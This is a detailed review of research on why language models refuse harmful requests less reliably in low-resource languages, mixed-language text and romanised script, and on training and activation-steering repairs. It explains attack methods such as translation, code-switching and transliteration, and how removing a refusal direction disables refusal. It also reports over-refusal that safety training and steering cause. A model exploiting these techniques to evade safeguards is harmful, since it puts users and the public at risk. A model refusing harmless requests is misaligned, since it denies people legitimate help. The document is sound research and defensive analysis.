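The older scores come from a version of MMLU that professional translators put into 14 languages, whereas Anthropic now uses Global-MMLU, which covers 42. The newer models were also allowed the maximum amount of reasoning before they answered, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. On the older test alone, Yoruba scores also rose, from 64.9% for Sonnet 3.5 v2 to 76.4% for Sonnet 4.

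In terms of the invented example, the best models used to understand Yoruba somewhat like Borran and now understand it almost like Alvish. We don't know whether their refusals have improved as much, because Anthropic's system cards cover neither language.

### Training methods that narrow the gap

The most direct fix is to generate safety examples in more languages. In 2023, Deng and colleagues did this automatically with a method called Self-Defense. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the examples, training the finished model a little further, and it gave substantially fewer unsafe answers.

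The quality of such data matters. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, researchers trained open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Ambiguous refusals in the training data raised the attack success rate by up to 16.6 points until the researchers filtered them out.

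**Reward-gap optimisation.** Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's own behaviour in English as the target for other languages. They start by measuring how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − average log-probability per token of the unsafe answer

For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. So a token of the safe answer was typically almost five times as probable as a token of the unsafe answer in English, but only about 5% more probable in Swahili. The attack success rate was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili.

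The team translated 100 English examples into six languages with Google Translate. They then trained the model to bring its reward gap in each language closer to the original English gap. A second term in the training objective penalised changes to the model's internal representation of English requests, to protect what already worked.

On the MultiJail requests, the average attack success rate fell from 31.9% to 6.0%. In Swahili it fell from 37.8% to 10.8%, while DPO on the same examples left it almost unchanged at 37.1%. The improvement was smaller for Google's Gemma 2, whose Bengali rate fell only from 20.3% to 16.5%. Llama's average score on a knowledge test in the six languages fell slightly, from 45.4% to 44.7%, but its score on maths problems rose.

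**English-anchored self-distillation.** *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs translated requests but no written answers. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example, along with the English version and an instruction to reason in English and reply in Bengali. The student receives only the Bengali request.

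Training moves the student's prediction at each token towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. A token counts for more when the teacher gives it a high probability and the student gives it a low one, which often happens at the words that determine whether a reply is a refusal.

Qin and colleagues trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but not Swahili, and tested on ten languages. Their results for Llama 3 8B also show that other methods can have drawbacks.

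| Training method | Attack success, ten languages | Attack success, Swahili | Multilingual knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 21.2% | 69.5% | 48.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.5% | 50.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 8.4% | 53.3% | 41.5% |
| Reward-gap optimisation | 11.8% | 14.9% | 47.9% |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 4.1% | 48.2% |

Plain fine-tuning made the model safer on average but sharply lowered its score on the knowledge test, to 17.7%. Guessing would score about 25% on a four-option test, which suggests that the model often failed to give a readable answer.

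Self-distillation did less well with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, whose attack success rate in Swahili fell from 94.9% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the version of the method. The rate stayed high mostly because the team counts unusable replies as successful attacks. In the version with a rate of 63.8%, 6.7% of replies were unsafe and 57.1% were unusable. Training had taught the model to reason safely in English, but it still couldn't write a proper reply in Swahili. The method also depends on good translations and on a model that already refuses reliably in English.

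Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues that adds a term to the training objective to make the model's internal representations of the same request point in a similar direction in every language. The method needs no sample answers in the languages it is meant to protect. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) pursues a similar aim with 802 harmful English requests and their safe answers, translated into languages such as Chinese, Bengali and Thai. Other methods adjust a model's activations directly instead of retraining it on examples.

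Developers also need to repeat safety tests whenever they teach a model a new language. Dan and colleagues describe research in which training on harmless text in a low-resource language weakened refusal. A team that adapts a downloaded model for Hausa speakers could therefore make it less safe without using any harmful examples.

### What safety training costs speakers of different languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured whether models had become less helpful with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Knowledge and maths tests don't measure this loss. They tested in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, comparing four open models with versions from which developers had removed the tendency to refuse. GPT-5-mini judged which of the two answers was more helpful.

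safety cost = share of comparisons in which the version without safety training gives the more helpful answer

Comparing two versions of one model helps separate the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in a language. The researchers approximated the "untrained" versions by editing finished models, but the editing affected ordinary tasks about equally in every language. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the judge on the winner in 88% to 93% of cases where neither called a tie.

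Safety training reduced helpfulness clearly more in other languages than in English for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, while the differences were smaller for Llama 3.3. In many languages, it also reduced harmful answers less than in English. In Chinese, safety improved about as much as in English, but helpfulness still fell more in most of the models.

Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of requests, but not on the other two sets, where both versions usually answered and the safety-trained one tended to give less complete or less practical information. Counting refusals would miss this difference, and so would a user who saw only one of the answers.

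Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, with a cost of 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% in four other languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training having less effect outside English, so the lower cost comes with weaker protection.

They reproduced the pattern with two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that had not yet had any safety training. They trained both copies on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary ones. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the other languages, which fits the evidence that English safety training carries over only partly. The result doesn't confirm the higher safety cost outside English that the team found in other models.

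The other five languages all have at least a moderate amount of web text. This study did not measure how much safety training disadvantages people who write in Swahili, Yoruba or Hausa.

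## Whether the model misses the harm or fails to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili but would refuse it in English may not represent the Swahili version as harmful, perhaps because it represents the text's meaning only roughly. Or it may represent the harm, but too weakly to produce a refusal. The reply can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the model to tell which occurred.

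The fix depends on whether the model misses the harm or fails to act on it. A model that misses the harm needs to learn more of the language, which takes a lot of text, while one that represents the harm without acting on it may need only a small adjustment. For plainly harmful requests, the evidence mostly points to a failure to act, but it is much less clear for requests that closely resemble harmless ones.

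### Measuring harmfulness inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which appears in several of these studies, has 28 layers, and each of its activations contains 3,584 numbers.

To find out whether activations carry information about harm, researchers run many harmful and harmless requests through a model and save one activation for each, usually at the last token. They average the two groups separately and subtract one average from the other:

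harmfulness direction = (harmful mean − harmless mean) ÷ length of that difference

Dividing by the length gives every direction a length of one. The harmfulness score of a request is how far its activation lies along the direction. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

harmfulness score = activation · harmfulness direction

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (5, 4) and a harmless mean of (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with the activation (4, 3) scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, which is closer to the harmful mean's score (6.2) than to the harmless mean's (1.2).

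In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that a direction of this kind controls refusal. They calculated it separately for each of 13 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless English requests. Removing the direction from a model's activations made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones too. For example, with the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, calling the information potentially harmful.

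Arditi and colleagues call this the refusal direction, but they calculate it from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the two names can refer to almost the same measurement. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that in three small models, activations at the end of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the fixed text that closes the user's turn, the activations grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. At the earlier position, harmful requests that the models went on to answer still grouped with other harmful requests.

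The team also added a question to harmless requests about whether they could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the direction from the earlier position made the models more likely to answer yes. Pushing them along the direction from the later position tended to make the models answer no, as if refusing. A model can therefore represent harm and still comply, at least in English.

### The English direction in other languages

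*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the refusal direction works outside English. The team, which is not the one that created XSafety, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate and called the collection PolyRefuse. Removing the English direction weakened refusal in every language. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect.

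Adding the English direction strengthened refusal. Gemma 2 then answered no harmful requests in most of the languages, but in Yoruba it still answered 28%, down from 58%.

If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why refusal is weaker outside English. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages, which is a form of missing the harm. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are well apart, and one near 0 means they overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the four other languages they report.

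The details fit this explanation poorly. Llama's groups were further apart in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to how tightly its harmful requests cluster, but separation by this measure still doesn't predict refusal very well.

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, as Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* Ivanova tested Qwen2.5 14B in three more: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian and about 90% in the other two languages. Adding the English refusal direction reduced these rates to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

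The Bashkir and Tajik requests did not produce a useful direction of their own at layer 30, where Ivanova measured all the languages. They did resemble English at other layers, most closely at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and around layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. Testing a single layer can therefore miss information present at other layers.

Adding a direction shows that the model can refuse in Bashkir, but it can't show whether the model recognised the harm, because the same treatment made Gemma refuse to talk about yoga. To test whether the model recognises harm, researchers have to leave the activations unchanged and check whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones.

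### Harm is still readable when models don't refuse

Aziz and colleagues made that check in 23 languages, nine of which they added to PolyRefuse. They first measured refusal in three models, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language.

| Harmful requests refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
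| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

GPT-4o-mini labeled which replies were refusals, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 92.5% of 600 replies in low-resource languages. In most of the disagreements, it had labeled an answer as a refusal, so the true refusal rates for these languages are probably a little lower.

The team then calculated a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score requests in all 23 languages. They summarised the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. In several languages, the AUC was high but the refusal rate was low.

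A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests without affecting the model's behaviour, so the researchers also tested what happened when they removed the direction. Refusal in the high-resource languages fell to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. So the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Swahili or Khmer is one the models rely on to refuse in English.

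In the low-resource languages, harmful requests scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though languages in the lower tiers needed more of it.

### How every harmful request can fall below the threshold

An invented example shows how a model can separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly and still refuse none of the harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses every request with a harmfulness score above 6. The table gives scores for three harmless and three harmful requests in English and in two made-up languages, Dovan and Elmish.

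| Language | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Harmful requests refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 1, 2 | 8, 9, 10 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Dovan | −6, −5, −4 | 2, 3, 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| Elmish | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 0 of 3 | 1 |

In each language, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. A threshold of 0 would sort the Dovan requests correctly, and 1.3 would sort the Elmish ones. The model uses a threshold of 6 for all three languages, so it answers everything in Dovan and Elmish.

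Dovan has the same gap between harmful and harmless requests as English, but all its scores are 6 points lower. Adding any amount between 4 and 10 to every score would fix the problem. In Elmish the gap is smaller, and the amount has to be between 4.5 and 4.9. With less than that, some harmful requests stay below the threshold, and with more, the model refuses some harmless ones.

Real scores overlap, and real models don't have such a sharp cut-off, so making the same addition for every request is likely to cause mistakes. It is safer to first decide whether a request looks harmful, using a threshold suited to the language, and then strengthen refusal only if it does.

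### A repair that needs a few dozen examples

Aziz and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't require retraining the model. They train a simple classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one, and then adjust it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the language they want to protect. If the classifier labels a new request harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction while the model writes its reply. If the label is harmless, the system removes the direction. Replies take 0.7% to 2.2% longer.

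The team measured what they call selectivity, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. They compared their method with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also adjust activations, after giving all three the same examples. The figures are averages over three models and six low-resource languages.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity in points |
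|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 43.9% | 9.8% | about 34 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| Aziz and colleagues | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST was no more selective than the unmodified models, because it increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests by about the same amount. AdaSteer made the models refuse more than half of all harmless requests. The new method raised selectivity by about 20 points, but the models still answered a third of the harmful requests.

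The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. The repair lowered its selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 when it used only examples from high-resource languages, but raised it to 41.5 when it also used the 64 target-language examples. Qwen and Gemma improved even without the target-language examples.

Aziz and colleagues also report that the repair didn't lower the models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test. This is weak reassurance, because the models scored between 23% and 35% before the repair, not far from guessing, and so had little knowledge to lose.

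The balance between the two explanations seems to vary by model. Among the requests that still got through, the classifier had labelled 94% harmless in Gemma. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% harmful, but the model answered them even with the direction added. Llama's remaining failures were split about evenly between the two labels. A mistake by the classifier doesn't prove that the model itself missed the harm, but missed harm is a more plausible explanation for Gemma's remaining failures than for Qwen's.

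A separate test used IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The repair raised Qwen's refusal rate from 6% to 68% and Gemma's from 15% to 89%, so the effect doesn't depend on Google Translate. Some of the requests are about matters specific to Indonesia, such as local religious tensions. The classifier missed only about 3% of those, but Llama answered around half of them.

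### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after studying four African languages (Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi). They built a dataset, LoDNA, from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests and also wrote versions adapted to local culture.

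The team calculated a refusal direction from English requests alone. They then asked how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along it in each African language, as a percentage of the distance in English:

retained component = (r_English · r_language) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100

Here r is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean in a given language, not scaled to unit length. The formula is equivalent to dividing the gap between the two groups' average scores in the African language by the gap in English, with both measured along the English direction. At 100%, the groups are as far apart as in English. At 0%, they have the same average score, and a negative figure means that harmless requests score higher on average than harmful ones.

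For literal translations, the retained component was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B in Swahili, at 27%. Adapting the requests to local culture changed the figures by about three percentage points at most, so unfamiliar cultural references can't explain the weak signal.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to the English safety mechanism, which is also a form of failing to act. But their evidence that the models understood the requests is thin. They note that the literal and adapted versions produced almost the same direction, but the two versions often differ by only a word or two, so their activations would be similar even if the model understood neither. They also cite a reply from Mistral's 7B model as a clear case of understanding a Swahili request without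 refusing it, but the comment printed with that example describes the model's understanding as limited.

The researchers did not measure refusal rates directly because they considered automatic judges unreliable in these languages. Instead, they calculated the probability that the models would produce a standard refusal phrase, which was about 1%. They give no comparable figure for English. A model that refuses in its own words would also score low on this measure, so the 1% is hard to interpret.

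### How far the two studies conflict

A high AUC and a low retained component can both be correct, because the AUC depends on the gap between the groups relative to the spread of scores within each group, while the retained component depends only on the gap relative to the gap in English. In the invented example, the average scores are 8 points apart in English and 0.6 points apart in Elmish. The retained component in Elmish is therefore 0.6 ÷ 8 = 7.5%, within the range that Oppong and colleagues found, but the AUC is a perfect 1.

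A high retained component doesn't guarantee refusal either. Dovan's gap is as large as the English one, so its retained component is 100%, but the model still answers every harmful request.

The negative figures are harder to reconcile. Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Swahili and Amharic. In three of these four combinations of model and language, Oppong and colleagues found that harmless requests scored higher on average than harmful ones. That would normally produce an AUC below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5.

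Some of the disagreement could come from the reference direction, which Oppong and colleagues took from English and Aziz and colleagues took from ten languages. The layers differed too, with Oppong and colleagues using layer 16 throughout and Aziz and colleagues using layer 15 in Qwen and layer 10 in Llama.

A third study makes the choice of English an unlikely cause. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a classifier only on activations from English text and tested it on translated requests. With Qwen2.5 7B, it reached an AUC of 0.99 in Swahili and 0.98 in Amharic.

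The harmless text is a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless instructions into every language, so the harmful and harmless groups differed in much the same way in each. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless text from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of translated sentences for Twi, and general instruction datasets for the other three languages. In their study, the gap between harmful and harmless text in each language therefore reflects the type of text as well as the harm, which could reduce the retained component or even make it negative.

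The harmful requests also differed. PolyRefuse consists largely of blunt instructions to do something criminal or abusive, whereas LoDNA includes milder requests, such as asking a chatbot to prescribe antidepressants. A lower harmfulness score may be appropriate for those.

The studies do agree about Llama in Swahili. It had by far the largest retained component in LoDNA and, among the four shared combinations, the highest refusal rate in Aziz and colleagues' results, at 39%. This is consistent with refusal depending on how much of the English signal remains, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

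### Telling harmful requests from look-alikes

The harmless requests in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions unrelated to danger, so a classifier could separate them from harmful requests by topic, style or length without detecting harm. Balani and Panda found that token count alone reached an AUC of 0.69 on a similar set.

They therefore repeated their test with XSTest, a collection in which the harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, resemble harmful ones. They trained the classifier on English again and tested it in nine other languages.

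| Average AUC | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary harmless requests | Qwen2.5 7B, look-alikes | Aya Expanse 8B, ordinary harmless requests | Aya Expanse 8B, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, French, Mandarin | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi, Vietnamese, Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

With ordinary harmless requests, the classifier seemed to detect harm almost perfectly in every language. With look-alikes, it remained accurate in the high- and medium-resource languages but became much less reliable in the low-resource ones. In Amharic it did little better than chance in both models, at 0.56 and 0.55.

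Balani and Panda take this as evidence that the representation of harm itself deteriorates in low-resource languages, but translation errors could also explain the result. They used a small translation model, and many look-alikes depend on a double meaning. If the model translates "kill" literally, the question about the computer program may become strange or violent in Amharic. They checked the translations by converting them back into English, but a literal "kill" would come back as "kill" and pass the check.

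The team found that Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same translation scores, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by 0.04 or less in the other two. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. Telugu also needs far more tokens per word. Once the team accounted for both translation quality and token counts, resource tier no longer had a statistically significant effect. Nine languages are too few to tell whether the problem comes from the amount of training text or from how the tokenizer splits it.

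The paper describes its 200 "harmful" XSTest requests as safe ones written to resemble unsafe requests, which would mean that the test compared two harmless groups. This is probably a wording error, because XSTest contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests, and the group sizes in the paper match. An AUC of 0.997 in English would also be surprising if both groups were harmless.

If the result holds, models can often tell that a request in a low-resource language is about something dangerous but struggle to tell whether the person wants to do harm. Recognising the topic may be enough to refuse a blunt request for help with a crime, which fits what Aziz and colleagues found, but it isn't enough to answer the question about the frozen program.

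This matters for their repair because they tested it only on ordinary harmless requests. The repaired models refused 12.7% of those requests, and the rate could be considerably higher for innocent questions that contain alarming words. A developer would need to measure that rate before using the method.

### Small models and simple classifiers

All these studies rely on open models, because outsiders can't read the activations of Claude or GPT. Most of the multilingual results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which, unlike the strongest current models, score poorly on knowledge tests in low-resource languages. A model that understands Yoruba almost as well as English is less likely to fail because it misses the harm, but its threshold could still be wrong.

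Faruna (2026) reports the best-known larger test in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*. The method raises a request's harmfulness score whenever the score falls below a fixed minimum. In Llama 3.1 70B, it increased refusal of harmful requests by 96 to 100 percentage points in Hausa, Igala, Igbo and Yoruba. Faruna didn't measure how many harmless requests the 70B model then refused. The method made the 8B version of Llama 3 refuse nearly every harmless request, so the 70B model's increase may partly come from refusing everything.

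Some of the figures for the 8B model also can't be right. In Igbo, for example, Faruna reports a starting refusal rate of 30% and a gain of 80 points, which would make the final rate 110%. The method worsened refusal in Arabic in the 70B model, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the English direction carried over to Arabic in the models they tested. Faruna's study is a reason to repeat the experiment on large models, but it can't establish that the results from smaller models apply to large ones.

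The classifiers in this research are mostly linear probes, which multiply each number in an activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Aziz and colleagues therefore also removed the direction to see what happened. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be at another layer, as Ivanova found for Bashkir, or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

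Results also depend on the language used to train the probe. Balani and Panda trained theirs on English, so it could detect harm in Amharic only if the model represents it in much the same way as in English. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) instead trained a separate probe in each language, using closely matched harmful and harmless requests. Their probes detected harm in all but the lowest of four resource tiers. A model may therefore represent harm in a language such as Swahili in a form that a probe trained on English can't fully detect.

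## Mixed languages, romanised text and phonetic spelling

Most of the tests so far used one language at a time, in its usual script and with standard spelling. But many people switch between languages, type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, or spell words by ear every day, and safety data rarely includes such writing. Models usually refuse less reliably when harmful requests are written this way, although some of the highest published failure rates also count replies that were merely confused.

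### Three everyday ways of writing

Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in one text. Strictly, the term refers to switching between sentences, and mixing within a sentence is called code-mixing. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* that many people use the two terms interchangeably. Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one, and romanisation is transliteration into Latin letters. Phonetic respelling means spelling a word the way it sounds.

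| Form | "I need a new umbrella" |
|---|---|
| Hindi in its usual script | मुझे एक नया छाता चाहिए |
| Code-switching with English | मुझे एक new umbrella चाहिए |
| Transliteration | mujhe ek naya chhata chahiye |
| All three together | mujhe ek nyu ambrela chahiye |

Romanised Hindi has no single standard spelling. "Chhata" may also be written "chata" or "chaata", and a tokenizer can split each one differently. But Latin letters can still make a text easier for a model. Gupta and colleagues describe research in which romanised examples in the prompt improved results for languages with other scripts, because the models' vocabulary is mostly English. A model can therefore understand romanised text well without any safety training in it, which is another example of mismatched generalisation.

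### Mixing languages in one request

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, asked GPT-4o to blend all ten language versions of each MultiJail request into a single prompt. The 315 resulting prompts, called CSRT, average about eight languages each. They tested ten models and used GPT-4o to label the replies. The table shows averages across the six models in the main comparison.

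| Average for six models | English | Javanese | Ten-language mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 14.2% | 26.0% | 30.4% |
| Replies that showed understanding | 92.8% | 63.2% | 74.4% |

Yoo and colleagues report that attacks in mixed-language text succeed 46.7% more often than attacks in English. But their results show the success rate rising from 14.2% in English to 30.4% in mixed-language text, an increase of 114%. They probably divided the English rate by the mixed-language rate, which gives 46.7%, instead of the other way round.

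These rates are hard to compare with those in other studies. The CSRT study counted about 14% of English replies as "successful" attacks, while Deng and colleagues found about 1% unsafe answers to the same requests in English. About 97% of the English replies in the CSRT study contained a refusal, so most of the "successful" ones must have contained one too. Some models refuse and then give harmful details anyway, but this much overlap suggests that the label also covered borderline replies.

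People don't ordinarily write in eight languages at once, and Javanese alone produced most of the increase over English. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, attacks that mixed more languages succeeded more often, especially when the added languages were low-resource. Even mixtures of two languages, which are much closer to ordinary bilingual writing, succeeded more often than requests in one language. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception among the six models, at 3.2% for the ten-language mixture. Most of the MultiJail requests came from Anthropic's own data, so they may have been in the model's training data.

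### Which part of the request changes language

A mixed request can have its instruction in one language and its subject in another. For example, "Escribe un poema about lost umbrellas" and "Write a poem about paraguas perdidos" are the same request with the languages swapped. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared pairs like this in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* to test whether it matters which part is in which language.

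They divided harmful requests into an instruction and its harmful content, and put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of each request. After checks on the translations, 190 of the 300 sampled requests remained. The table shows how much more often each model refused when the instruction was in the other language than when the harmful content was.

| Difference in refusal, percentage points | Spanish | Chinese |
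|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 | +2.6 |

Most of the differences were in the same direction, with models refusing less when the harmful content was the part outside English. But running many tests will produce some differences by chance. After the team corrected for this, only Mistral's result in Spanish remained clear. They had added Mistral after seeing the first results. GPT-5.4 mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every version.

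Mistral gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the requests in English, 11.6% when the instruction was in Spanish and 22.6% when the content was in Spanish. The comparison holds the request, the target language and the number of translated parts constant. However, the Chinese content averaged 14.3 characters and the Chinese instructions 5.3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of translating the harmful content from the possible effect of having more Chinese or Spanish text of any kind.

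The checks also changed the mix of topics. Only 3 of the 20 chemical and biological requests remained, largely because the model checking the translations often gave no verdict on them. The results therefore provide little evidence about some of the most dangerous requests.

Mixing languages also weakens refusals when requests are spoken. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) played synthetic recordings in five European languages to nine models that accept audio. The models gave harmful answers to 16.4% of requests in one language, 17.0% of those that mixed English with another language and 20.9% of those that mixed two languages other than English. Misunderstanding can't explain the increase, because the models answered 70.9% of harmless requests in one language but 55.7% of those that mixed two languages other than English.

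### Four kinds of change in 18 languages

Ifebi and colleagues compared translation, code-switching and transliteration in one benchmark, Minionese. For each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, they had GPT-5.4 write a harmless one with the same structure and a similar length. They then made four changes to every request.

| Change | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Standard translation | Translated the whole request with Google Translate |
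| Code-switching | Translated only the words that distinguish the request from its twin and left the rest in English |
| Transliteration | Translated the request, then put it into Latin letters, or into Cyrillic for Romance languages |
| Translationese | Translated the request, translated it back into English, then translated it again |

With 18 languages, this makes 385 × 2 × 4 × 18 = 55,440 prompts. The languages fall into four tiers, from Tier 1 (such as English and French) to Tier 4 (such as Yoruba and Guaraní). The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

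With standard translation, the attack success rate was higher in languages with less training text. For Llama, it rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to nearly 80% in Tier 4. The Tier 4 average was about 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Translationese followed the same pattern, but its rates were clearly higher in some middle-tier languages. The success rate of code-switching depended much less on the tier, perhaps because most of the request stayed in English and the models could still follow it.

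The effect of transliteration depended more on script. In the top two tiers, models often answered romanised requests that they refused in the language's own non-Latin script. Russian showed the opposite pattern in Qwen, so script alone doesn't determine the result. In many languages that already use Latin letters, the success rate fell to almost zero.

Those near-zero rates look like an error. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so romanising it should change almost nothing, but Qwen's rate was 90% for standard translation and 0% for transliteration. Qwen also scored 0% in transliterated Yoruba, but the paper puts one of these two zeros 44 points below the English rate and the other 38 points below it, which can't both be right. This casts doubt on the claim that transliteration makes models safer in Latin-script languages, but not on the increase in non-Latin scripts.

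### The change between the second and third tiers

Each tier contains 16 or 20 combinations of a language and a change. Ifebi and colleagues sorted these by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied, and found a sharp drop in refusal after Tier 2.

| Combinations in which the model mostly refused | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
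| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

Sorting combinations into two groups like this can make a gradual change look sudden, since a small rise in the success rate may move a combination from one group to the other. Tier 3 also groups Swahili, which is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs, with Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi. Swahili had some of the highest success rates, but it supplies only 4 of the tier's 16 combinations, so it can't account for the whole drop.

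The Tier 4 figure for Aya is less credible. Ifebi and colleagues report that Aya complied in 19 of 20 combinations (95%), but also report a success rate of zero for two of the tier's languages after transliteration.

### When every reply except a refusal counts as a success

Minionese counts an attack as successful if WildGuard, a guard model, does not label the reply as a refusal. It first removes replies that are very short, have garbled characters or are in the wrong language. A fluent reply that misunderstood the question would still count as a success.

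By this rule, attacks on GPT-4 in one low-resource language would succeed 95% of the time, rather than the 29% that Yong and colleagues counted. The difference is smaller in languages that a model handles well. When Zhou and colleagues' requests combined a Spanish instruction with Chinese content, Gemini failed to refuse 15.3% of them and gave unsafe answers to 11.6%.

The Tier 4 rates in Minionese are therefore best read as upper limits on harmful answers, especially because the three models are small and probably weak in those languages. The team translated replies back into English before labelling them, which could add further errors. Ifebi and colleagues report that people agreed with WildGuard on every reply in a random check, but they don't say how many replies were checked. WildGuard can also label whether an answer is harmful, so a later study could report both rates.

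### A separate internal failure for each change

Ifebi and colleagues propose that the changes defeat refusal in different ways. They argue that with standard translation and translationese, particularly in Tier 3, the model represents the harm but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to trigger a refusal. They suggest that transliteration from a non-Latin script destroys the representation of harm at an earlier stage, and that code-switching interferes with how the model identifies the input language.

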